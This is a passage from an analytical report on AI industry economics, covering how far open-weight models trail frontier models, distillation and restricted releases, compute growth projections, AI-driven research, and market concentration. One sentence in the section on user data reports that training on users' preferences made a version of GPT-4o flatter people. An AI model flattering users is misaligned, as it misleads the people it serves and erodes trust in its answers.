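*Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that the three routes together narrow a tenfold compute gap but probably don't close it. It describes the evidence as limited and says another breakthrough as big as reasoning models could change this conclusion.

The measured lags allow a rough check of how much general progress helps followers catch up. Suppose a follower trains with a tenth of the leader's compute, and the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated. With no other help, the follower would match a leader's model after log 10 / log 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. The actual lag is closer to six months. General progress gives a gain of √6, or about 2.4-fold, in half a year, so the remaining fourfold gain must have come from something else. If efficiency improves only threefold a year, the remaining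 gain is nearly sixfold. Either result fits Epoch AI's guess that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, though skilled research or waste by leaders could also explain it.

Some individual comparisons look better for the followers. Epoch AI's table lists 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5 and a speculative 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it with about an eleventh of the compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking came out 16 days after xAI's Grok 4 and scored only 1.6 points lower with about a hundredth of the compute, although Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. These cases show that a follower with a tenth of the compute or less needn't be years behind.

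These cases are weaker evidence that followers can take the lead. GPT-5 was no longer the best model when Kimi K2.5 came out, and neither Grok 4 nor Qwen3-235B Thinking was far ahead of models from the spring. Kimi K3's win in front-end coding is stronger evidence, because it beat the newest American models on a task that customers pay for. But its results on other tasks were worse, and a ranking doesn't measure how much compute Moonshot used. Epoch AI's judgement still holds for general capability, but a follower can sometimes lead in a particular use.

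### Restricted models

Leaders can make distillation harder by limiting who uses their strongest models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend software against attack. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say that a comparable open-weight model arrived about five months later. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a lag only slightly longer for the same model.

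Five months is within the four-to-seven-month range AISI had measured for earlier models, so the restriction didn't noticeably lengthen this lag. One reason may be that OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available to developers the same month. A restriction by one leader does little to stop distillation if a rival sells a model nearly as good, and AISI counts both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen.

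Leaders can also restrict particular abilities instead of a whole model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same model as Claude Fable 5.2, but with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic sells Fable to the public and offers Mythos only to verified organisations and to some business customers through a security product. Followers can still collect Fable's answers on most subjects but will find it harder to copy the restricted skills. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on answers from models that refuse such requests, it would have had few good examples.

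Hiding a model's reasoning has a similar effect, because the follower sees the answer without the steps that led to it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, and that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six. The US government was also making it harder for Chinese developers to rent chips elsewhere in Asia, and Z.ai reportedly postponed releases because it lacked chips. If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase came from protecting outputs and how much from the chip shortage.

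Restricted release also distorts the measurements. The ECI includes only models with enough public results, so followers may trail the best existing model by more than the index shows. But if the leaders withhold their best model, the best closed model an ordinary customer can buy is weaker, so open-weight models compare better with it.

### The decision to publish weights

The lag of open-weight models also changes when developers change their minds about publishing weights, even if nobody has become better at building models. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but kept those of Muse Spark private when it released the model on 8 April 2026. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI, a level that closed models had first reached two months earlier. The best open-weight models that day were at a level that GPT-5 had reached eight months earlier. If Meta had published Muse Spark's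 weights, the lag would have dropped from eight months to two.

Other developers have become more restrictive too. Moonshot attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to K2. Alibaba published a small version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a permissive licence but limited commercial use of the largest version. In November 2026 it released Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights. RedMonk suspects that one cause is uncertainty about how to make money from open-weight models.

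But some firms have become more open. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after R1 and published the weights of ERNIE 4.5. OpenAI, which had kept its main language models closed since GPT-3, released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December 2026. Of the 96 models RedMonk tracks, 51 percent are open in some form.

Developers can also delay releasing the weights instead of withholding them. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. If it kept to that plan, 11 of the 95 days in Raschka's figure were spent waiting for the weights of a model that was already in service. Customers could use K3 on Moonshot's terms from launch, but they had to wait for the weights before they could adapt it or run it on their own machines. RedMonk finds that such delays have generally grown longer, and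 that developers now impose them more for commercial reasons than for safety reviews.

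## Projecting the pace of progress and the gap between developers

Open-weight models have recently trailed the leaders by about six months. A forecaster also has to judge how fast the field will move and whether developers with small budgets will catch up or fall further behind. Both depend heavily on how long the largest developers can keep multiplying their compute. An algorithm-led field seems slower, since its progress would come mainly from better algorithms instead of from both algorithms and compute, and simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of how much slower.

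### The time to a thousandfold gain

The yearly growth factors of compute and efficiency multiply. If their product is g, a thousandfold rise in effective compute takes

years = ln 1,000 / ln g

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* put the growth of training compute at four- to fivefold a year, close to the fivefold growth in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If compute grows 4.5-fold and efficiency threefold, g is 13.5 and the time is 6.91 / 2.60, or about 2.7 years. Epoch AI estimates that chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so developers' compute would still grow about 1.3-fold a year if they stopped raising their budgets. The table gives the time under each assumption and repeats the calculation with the sixfold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated.

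| Yearly growth in compute | Efficiency grows 3× a year | Efficiency grows 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5× | 2.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.3× (flat spending, better chips) | 5.1 years | 3.4 years |
| None | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to relate compute to ECI scores. On its figures, a thousandfold rise in compute corresponds to about 45 points. By comparison, GPT-5.5 scores only about 8 points higher than GPT-5.

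Whether an algorithm-led field would be slower depends on budgets. With flat spending, the field would take between 1.6 and 1.9 times as long, and efficiency would have to improve more than tenfold a year to make up for the lost spending. If algorithms took the lead because discovery sped up while budgets kept growing, the field would move faster than it does now (2.1 years in the top row).

The table also assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate whatever happened to compute. That is doubtful, because developers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the rate of discovery is proportional to

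A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute available for experiments. λ is how strongly extra compute speeds up discovery, and β is how quickly good ideas become harder to find. In the long run, the logarithm of A then grows λ/β times as fast as the logarithm of E. If compute grows half as fast, so does algorithmic efficiency.

Flat spending would then slow progress much more. Growth of 1.3-fold a year is only 17 percent as fast as growth of 4.5-fold, measured in logarithms, so a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would shrink to about 1.2-fold. A thousandfold rise in effective compute would take about 15 years instead of 5.1. If the yearly efficiency gain started at sixfold, the same rise would take 12 years instead of 3.4. The true delay on this assumption would be somewhat shorter, because algorithmic progress wouldn't slow to the new rate at once.

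Whitfill's team used the same reasoning to forecast *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The research organisation METR measures it on software tasks. OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. On that path, a model with a time horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If the model had to succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay would be seven years, because more of the progress would come after the slowdown. The size of the delay is more useful than the dates, which are based on the assumption that time horizons double every seven months, as they did from 2019 to 2025.

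The team checked part of this model on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the methods are nearly the same and only the compute varies. Time horizons rose with compute along roughly parallel straight lines on logarithmic axes, and a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but it doesn't test the assumption behind the slowdown, that a shortage of experiments holds back discovery.

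Human researchers could make up for some of the missing experiments, though a firm that stops buying chips will probably stop hiring too. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and had no reason to look for others. If compute stopped growing, they might search for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. At the other extreme, methods might help only when there is enough compute to use them, in which case progress on a fixed amount of compute would eventually stop, however many ideas researchers had.

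### How long compute can keep growing

The leading developers' computing power has been growing faster than the chip supply, which can't continue forever. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch illustrates the trend with two developers that together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute, a little above its estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples, their share grows by a third each year.

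| Years from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the two developers | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

Epoch AI rounds the final figure to about 80 percent. Total compute would grow 243-fold over the five years, so everyone else's compute would still grow about 48-fold. The two leaders' compute would grow 1,024-fold, making the gap much wider.

The limit may come sooner. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock grew at that rate and the two leaders still quadrupled their compute each year, they would hold more than 80 percent of it in about three years. But OpenAI's plans suggest slower growth. It expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that 12 gigawatts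 would mean OpenAI's electrical power grew 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold before, although newer chips also do more computation per watt.

Once the leaders use most of the world's AI compute, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. To sustain fourfold yearly growth with chips that improve by 30 percent a year, the industry would have to roughly triple its investment every year. Epoch AI expected investment to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's output. Investment already took most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. If it tripled twice more, it would reach about 9 percent of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

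Investors may also hesitate long before that. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that because returns are so uncertain, investors will put in some money, wait to see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next step. Larger projects take longer to build, so each round takes longer than the last.

Training time is another source of growth that is running out. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, and developers will reach that length around 2027 (90 percent interval 2025 to 2029). Without longer runs, annual growth in training compute would fall from 4.5-fold to about 3.2-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

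The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* expects funding to fall behind the current pace after about 2029 if AI hasn't become a transformative commercial success by then. Repeating this decade's increase in pre-training compute would then take until about 2050. Such success no longer looks remote. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, although Epoch AI considers that growth rate almost certainly unsustainable. Local opposition is another obstacle, and according to Cunningham and colleagues it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects that quarter.

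It therefore makes sense to assume that frontier compute will grow 4.5-fold a year for the next two or three years and more slowly after that. If it then grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, and algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, effective compute will take 3.4 years to grow a thousandfold. In the pessimistic case, spending stays flat, but developers would still keep adding chips and training new models.

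### Why a small budget might catch up

A slowdown by the leading developers would help followers, but *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* argues that followers will catch up even without one. Gundlach and colleagues imagine two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. The "meek" developer spends $1,000 on every new model, while the other multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make that computation 2.8 times as efficient. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year and the large developer's 14-fold.

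On their scaling law, the gap in loss between the two developers after t years is

gap = 1070 × [(3.92^t × 10²⁰)^(−0.155) − (14^t × 10²⁰)^(−0.155)]

The floor of 1.7 cancels out. The table works through the formula.

| Years | Large developer's budget | Meek loss above the floor | Large developer's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 2 | $13,000 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
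| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap widens at first because both models are far above the floor, where extra compute improves them a lot. After a few years, the large developer has little left to gain, while the meek developer can still improve substantially and gets cheaper chips and better methods without spending more. By the tenth year, the large developer spends 340,000 times as much as the meek developer for a lead less than half as big as in the third.

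The gap is widest after

ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

This result depends on the scaling law. With the flatter curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

The starting date is when a given budget could still pay for a leading model, which for $1,000 was 2017. GPT-2 cost an estimated $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, so a developer that stayed at that budget would have been furthest behind around 2022. By the same formula, a developer that has kept to GPT-4's compute budget since 2023, starting with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have reached its peak disadvantage of only about 0.03 in mid-2026.

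Gundlach and colleagues expect customers who only want to run a model to catch up even faster. They assume that the size of model a customer can run for a fixed price grows ninefold a year, the slowest of the trends they found. If the price falls tenfold, the customer can run a model ten times as large, which a developer would normally train with about a hundred times as much compute. Eventually, a customer with a fixed budget can afford to run the best model, provided a developer sells access to it or publishes its weights.

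They also looked for convergence in actual test scores. Among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best score on MMLU-Pro had moved much closer to the best score overall. But when they compared models of a fixed size, which is a closer proxy for a fixed training budget, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. They call the data inconclusive. The price comparison may partly reflect large developers selling cheap versions of their own models, which would help customers but not small developers.

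### Small differences in loss and large differences in use

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy concludes from the shrinking gap that users will find it increasingly hard to tell cheap models from expensive ones. A formula from Gundlach and colleagues can test this. An ideal observer, who knows the probability that each model gives to every token of human text, needs about 2.65 / gap tokens to identify the better model with 95 percent confidence. The observer needs 13 tokens at the widest gap, 0.20, and 30 tokens, or about two sentences, after ten years. A human reader would need much more text, but the two models would still be far from identical.

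More seriously, loss may be the wrong measure. A year later, several of the same researchers showed in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) that the small developer always catches up in the long run on a measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap disappears only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

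They give the example of two software engineers who use AI. One checks the code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks, so she gains little from a better model once models succeed nearly every time. Her colleague wants to hand over the longest possible job, so he keeps benefiting as models improve. A model that makes an uncorrected mistake in 2 percent of its steps can finish a job of about 34 steps half the time. Lowering the error rate by just one percentage point, to 1 percent, doubles that length to about 69 steps.

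Under the scaling law used here, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much compute. This factor stays the same as models improve, so a developer whose budget keeps multiplying can keep halving its errors.

Fogelson and colleagues also projected the time horizons of a frontier developer and a meek one, assuming both had equal effective compute when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. They used slightly different growth rates and METR's older seven-month doubling time. They describe the results as stylized estimates, not forecasts. The table applies their published formulas.

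| Years after GPT-4 | Frontier time horizon | Meek time horizon | Frontier success on one-hour tasks | Meek success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 minutes | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | Over 99.9% | 97% |

All four columns describe the same two developers. By the tenth year, the meek model is almost as good as the frontier model at a one-hour task, while the frontier model can complete a task that would take a person about seven years of full-time work. Someone who needs help with letters and lesson plans could use either, but a drug company might pay a great deal for the frontier model.

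The same split exists in chess. A program on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so extra computing power makes no difference against a human, though it may still decide a game against another program.

Gundlach and colleagues raised some of these doubts themselves. Their scaling law describes how well a model predicts a fixed body of human text. Developers now also train models by trial and error and on text that other models have written, so a model can learn skills that the original text doesn't contain. The floor of 1.7 may be a poor guide to how far those skills can go. The convergence argument is therefore strongest for ordinary tasks that people already do well, and weakest for long projects and direct competition.

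### AI systems that do the research

The meek-models argument also assumes that both developers benefit equally from new algorithms. This is harder to defend if AI systems do much of the research, because a developer with more compute can run more of those systems.

Cunningham and colleagues collected the evidence from 2026. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. In April, its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64 percent of comparisons, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures come from the developers themselves, and lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries. In a METR survey, technical workers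 estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Models still did poorly on complex debugging.

Cunningham and colleagues then ask whether better AI could speed up research enough to keep progress accelerating, even with no further growth in staff or compute. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. It requires

R × S × K > 1

R is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. S is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point. K is the number of ECI points a model gains when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by 1. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes R equal to 1, and estimate K at about 6.5. S must then exceed 1/6.5, so each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

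Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual effect by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period, and Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. The researchers conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

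The estimated effect may be closer to the threshold than it looks. If efficiency improves sixfold a year instead of threefold, R rises to 1.63 and the threshold falls to about 9 percent, the same as the estimated effect. The effect may also have grown recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points was worth 19 percent. On the other hand, Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very probably too high, and faster coding speeds up only part of the research. Research effort may also have grown more than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold.

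Forecasters disagreed widely about how fast AI would progress. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

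AI-led research could widen the gap between developers even without self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues measure a developer's AI labour as the compute it uses to run AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for their quality. Older estimates imply that this factor rises by 16 to 35 percent for each ECI point. In early 2026, closed models led open-weight models by an average of eight points. A developer with that lead and ten times a rival's compute would have 33 to 110 times as much AI labour. Followers can narrow the quality gap by renting the leader's public model, but they can't rent one the leader keeps for its own research.

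How much this matters depends on AI labour's share of research spending, which no developer has published. By Cunningham and colleagues' method, if the share is a tenth, an advantage of 33 to 110 times in AI labour gives only 1.4 to 1.6 times the total research effort, other things being equal. If the share is half, the same advantage gives six to ten times the total effort.

Some evidence suggests that adding more AI agents to research soon stops helping. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, the small model used in the public speed-run. They found cheap improvements at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1 percent. A small developer can afford a few thousand dollars, so a large budget for agents would have bought little more on this task. But testing changes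 to NanoGPT costs little. At frontier scale, a developer also needs compute to test what its agents suggest, which gives richer developers a second advantage.

The formula from *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* can show how private progress would change the gap. In the second row of the table, the large developer's AI researchers improve its methods tenfold a year, while public methods still improve 2.8-fold. In the third row, the large developer's methods improve 2.8-fold a year, but the developer keeps so much secret that public methods improve only 1.5-fold.

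| Assumption | Gap is widest after | Widest gap | Gap after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's methods improve 2.8× a year | 3.3 years | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Leader 10×, public methods 2.8× | 2.7 years | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Leader 2.8×, public methods 1.5× | 4.3 years | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Faster progress by the leader widens the gap for a few years but hardly changes it after ten, because the leader reaches the floor sooner. Secrecy has a more lasting effect, because the meek developer relies on public methods to catch up. For abilities with a ceiling, how quickly methods leak therefore matters more to a forecast than how fast the leaders improve. The length of task a model can complete has no such limit, so a tenfold yearly gain in the leader's methods would keep widening the gap.

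## Working out how many suppliers the market can hold

A developer that keeps multiplying its budget can stay ahead on long or difficult tasks, but only while customers or investors pay for it. The number of developers that can do this depends on how much customers spend on AI and how much each developer must spend before it has anything to sell.

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides a developer's costs into pre-training, paid for once, adaptation, paid for once per kind of use, and answering queries, which costs a little each time. Suppose development costs $10 billion a year and serving each customer costs $20. The average cost per customer is $120 with 100 million customers and $40 with 500 million. One firm could serve all 500 million for $20 billion, while two firms would spend a total of $30 billion because each has to develop its own model.

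This cost advantage favours few firms but doesn't settle how many. A second firm can survive if customers spend enough to cover both firms' development costs.

### A simple model of entry

Economists often treat entry as a two-step game (Polo, 2019, *Entry games and free entry equilibria*). Firms first decide whether to pay a set-up cost, and those that pay then compete for customers. Each firm anticipates the profit it would make, so firms keep entering until one more would lose money.

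In a simple version, customers spend a fixed total S, whatever the price. Each of n identical firms decides how much to supply, and the price adjusts until everything sells. Each firm then gets 1/n of the spending, and keeps 1/n of that revenue as its margin after the cost of serving customers. It earns S/n² before its sunk cost F, so entry stops near

n = √(S/F)

The table shows what each firm would earn if customers spent $100 billion a year.

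| Number of firms | Sales per firm | Margin after serving costs | Earnings before sunk cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50 billion | 50% | $25 billion |
| 3 | $33 billion | 33% | $11 billion |
| 5 | $20 billion | 20% | $4 billion |
| 10 | $10 billion | 10% | $1 billion |

The market has room for ten firms if F is $1 billion a year and for two if F is $25 billion. It must become four times as large to hold twice as many firms, because each newcomer takes customers from the others and pushes down the price.

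A forecaster has to measure S and F over the same period. Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use was running at about $26 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, not counting staff. With F at that level, the market would hold two equal developers if customers spent $104 billion a year, and five if they spent $650 billion.

The result also depends on price competition: the harder firms compete on price, the fewer the market can hold. If they sell identical products and undercut each other freely, two firms are enough to push the price down to the cost of serving customers. Neither would recover its development costs, so only one would enter. If every firm kept a 50 percent margin however many rivals it had, n would equal S/(2F). A $100 billion market would then hold 50 firms when F is $1 billion, but still only two when F is $25 billion. Polo finds that,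 under very general conditions, profit per firm falls as firms enter, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact square root.

### When firms raise the cost of competing

The formula takes F as given. The economist John Sutton (1991), in *Sunk costs and market structure*, asked what happens when firms choose it themselves. (He is not the Sutton who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*.)

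A sunk cost is *exogenous* if the technology of production fixes it, like the cost of building the smallest factory that works. It is *endogenous* if firms choose to raise it to attract customers, for example by spending more on advertising or research. When sunk costs are exogenous, a growing market holds more firms. When they are endogenous, growth makes having the best product more profitable, so firms may spend the extra revenue on outdoing one another, and the market can stay concentrated however large it becomes. Sutton examined the theory using twenty food and drink markets in six countries.

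*Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) gives a numerical example based on Sutton's model. The minimum sunk cost is 101, and the cost of quality rises with the square of quality, so doubling quality roughly quadruples the cost. Firms begin to compete on quality once the market reaches a size of about 1,000. The table shows solutions to the paper's equations for larger markets.

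| Market size | Firms if sunk cost stays at 101 | Firms if they compete on quality | Sunk cost per firm if they compete on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 101 |
| 2,000 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 1,400 |
| 100,000 | 31.5 | 2.6 | 14,500 |

When the market grows a hundredfold, the number of firms that compete on quality falls slightly, because their sunk costs rise faster than sales. Customers still benefit, because when the market grows from 1,000 to 10,000, Ford and Stern's measure of value for money, quality divided by price, nearly triples, even though the price rises about 10 percent.

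The number of firms in a very large market depends on how steeply the cost of quality rises. If cost rises with the tenth power of quality instead of the square, doubling quality multiplies the cost by about a thousand. Outspending rivals then wins few customers, and the same equations give nearly seven firms instead of 2.6.

### Fitting the model to the two worlds

If progress comes mainly from better algorithms, the market resembles the exogenous case. A firm that can build a competitive model from widely known ideas needs only a modest sum to enter, and more firms enter as the market grows. If better methods cut that sum to a sixth each year while customers' spending stays the same, the number of firms the market can hold rises about 2.4-fold a year.

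But research is also an endogenous sunk cost. If progress came mainly from better algorithms, firms could compete for scarce researchers, buy private training data and keep their methods secret. All of this would raise the cost of staying competitive, even without huge training runs.

If AI progress depends mainly on compute, the market resembles the endogenous case, because a developer can improve its model by buying more compute. As customers spend more, each developer has reason to train on a larger scale than its rivals.

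Several things make this match imperfect too. Part of the cost of compute isn't sunk, because a firm that owns chips can rent them out if it fails. Developers can't increase their spending indefinitely if chip makers and lenders can't keep up. Some developers publish their weights, so a newcomer can start without paying for a training run. Google and Meta can pay for AI from their other businesses, so they may stay in a market too small to support them otherwise.

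The model also assumes that customers keep paying more for higher quality, which is doubtful for ordinary tasks. Once several AI systems write letters well, a supplier wins few customers for that task by doing a larger training run. Many suppliers could therefore survive by serving customers with ordinary tasks, while only a few compete for the hardest work.

The model treats all firms as equal and has them decide whether to enter before they compete. Polo points out that such models describe long-run forces, and that explaining how established firms keep newcomers out requires different models.

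### The case for concentration

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected a few firms to dominate the most advanced models and many to compete behind them. GPT-4 was then well ahead of its rivals. When the two researchers returned to the subject in November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4 on a ranking based on users' preferences. Users would prefer an answer from the best OpenAI model to one from the fourth-placed developer's model only about 58 percent of the time.

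Korinek and Vipra described the competition as fierce but saw forces that could end it. They compared AI with earlier digital platform markets, where many firms lost money for years until one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

Their argument about scale resembles the entry formula. The cost of building a leading model was rising so fast that a market of a given size could support fewer and fewer developers. The market was growing too, and they couldn't tell whether it would grow faster than costs. They thought rising costs had already contributed to the end of several independent developers. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in return for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai.

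General-purpose models also give developers *economies of scope*, meaning that one firm can serve several uses more cheaply than separate firms could. The same model can plan a holiday and find errors in computer code. A firm that trains a model only for travel agents has to recover the whole training cost from them, while the developer of a general model can spread its training cost over customers in many industries.

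User data might strengthen the leader further, since conversations with customers can help a developer improve its model and attract more customers. But Korinek and Vipra don't consider such data the main source of better quality. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that lagging firms can gain more from data than the leader if the usefulness of additional data falls quickly. They take customers' habits more seriously. A person who already pays a flat monthly fee for one assistant has little reason to pay for a second.

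Their other main concern is *vertical integration*, in which one company controls several stages of production. Google designs chips, trains models on them and puts the models into Gmail and its office software. A newcomer with an equally good model may have to rent chips from a competitor and then persuade customers to leave a product that already has AI built in. In 2023, Microsoft was charging $30 per user per month to add AI to its office software, and Google planned to charge the same. Vipra and Korinek saw this as a possible sign of an emerging duopoly. Integration can also lower prices, because a single company adds one profit margin where two separate companies would each add their own.

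### The case against a natural monopoly

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that development costs are small relative to the market. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, and compare this with perhaps $5 billion for answering queries and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for OpenAI in 2025.

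Comparing cost with market size is the right approach, but $1 billion is far too low for F. That figure covers one training run, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year, more than the revenue cited. Anthropic's more recent figures support the conclusion better. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in $17 billion and spent about $6.5 billion on compute for training, research and internal use.

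Goldstein and Salib also argue that followers soon destroy any monopoly. They cite the 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. If the cost of laying railway track had fallen as fast, they say, a rival could have built the same line two years later for an eighth of the price. In their view, a leader can charge monopoly prices only for abilities that no open-weight model has matched yet.

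This limits what a developer can charge for an old model, but the leaders keep releasing new ones. Anthropic earned its $17 billion in a quarter when customers could download models that were only months behind the frontier. Many customers evidently pay for the newest abilities, so fast followers don't necessarily create room for more suppliers at the frontier.

Goldstein and Salib say that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute, so it is fairly easy to offer something nearly as good as the best. That resembles the steep version of Sutton's model, which has nearly seven firms. But quality in that model means what customers will pay for, and a small improvement on a test can raise that sharply. The number of firms depends heavily on the cost of quality in this sense, which is unknown.

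The two sides disagree less about user data than they appear to. Goldstein and Salib consider user data nearly irrelevant now that developers train models on problems with checkable answers. They also note that too much training on users' preferences made one version of GPT-4o flatter people. But they concede that user data could matter again if developers start training models on physical work, where a person has to carry out the AI's instructions.

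Products also differ. Some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's. Others use one for programming and the other for mathematics, and may pay for both. In one of Polo's models, with five firms, each firm's profit is about eight times as high when products are moderately different (a substitutability of 0.5, where 1 means identical) as when they are nearly the same (0.9). This is partly because customers buy more in total when they have more variety.

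The essay leaves out vertical integration to keep the analysis of AI models simple. This is its largest gap, because a newcomer might be able to afford to train a model but still depend on a rival for chips or access to customers.

In his 2026 newsletter essay *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, Naam goes further and predicts that AI will be "hyper-competitive, democratized, and plural." He argues that no laboratory keeps a lead for long, that none has shown it can use a lead to progress faster, and that open-weight models are about three months behind. The stricter measurements discussed earlier put the lag closer to six months. He also cites a mid-2025 estimate that consumers got about $14 of value from AI for every dollar of revenue AI companies received.

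### Revenue, prices and changes of lead

The ranking of suppliers by revenue has changed quickly. According to figures that Korinek and Vipra collected, OpenAI's models powered 69 percent of a small market for generative AI at the end of 2023, 39 percent through OpenAI's own products and 30 percent through Microsoft's. Google had 7 percent, and Anthropic was too small to list separately. In early March 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $25 billion, according to a press report cited by Goldstein and Salib. By the end of that month, Anthropic's had reached $30 billion.

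OpenAI still had over 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. Anthropic's growth came largely from programming, where businesses pay much more per user, so a firm can lead in users without leading in revenue.

Shares of use can also mislead because models differ in price. Chinese models handled 63 percent of companies' use on OpenRouter in early July 2026. If they cost a tenth as much per unit of use as the others, they accounted for only about 15 percent of spending.

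Prices for a given level of ability have fallen steeply. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. This eightfold fall took less than four months, from o3's release in April 2025 to GPT-5's in August, not the roughly eight months Goldstein and Salib give. Naam reports falls of up to 100-fold in under a year. The cost of a finished task may fall by less, because newer models often write much longer answers.

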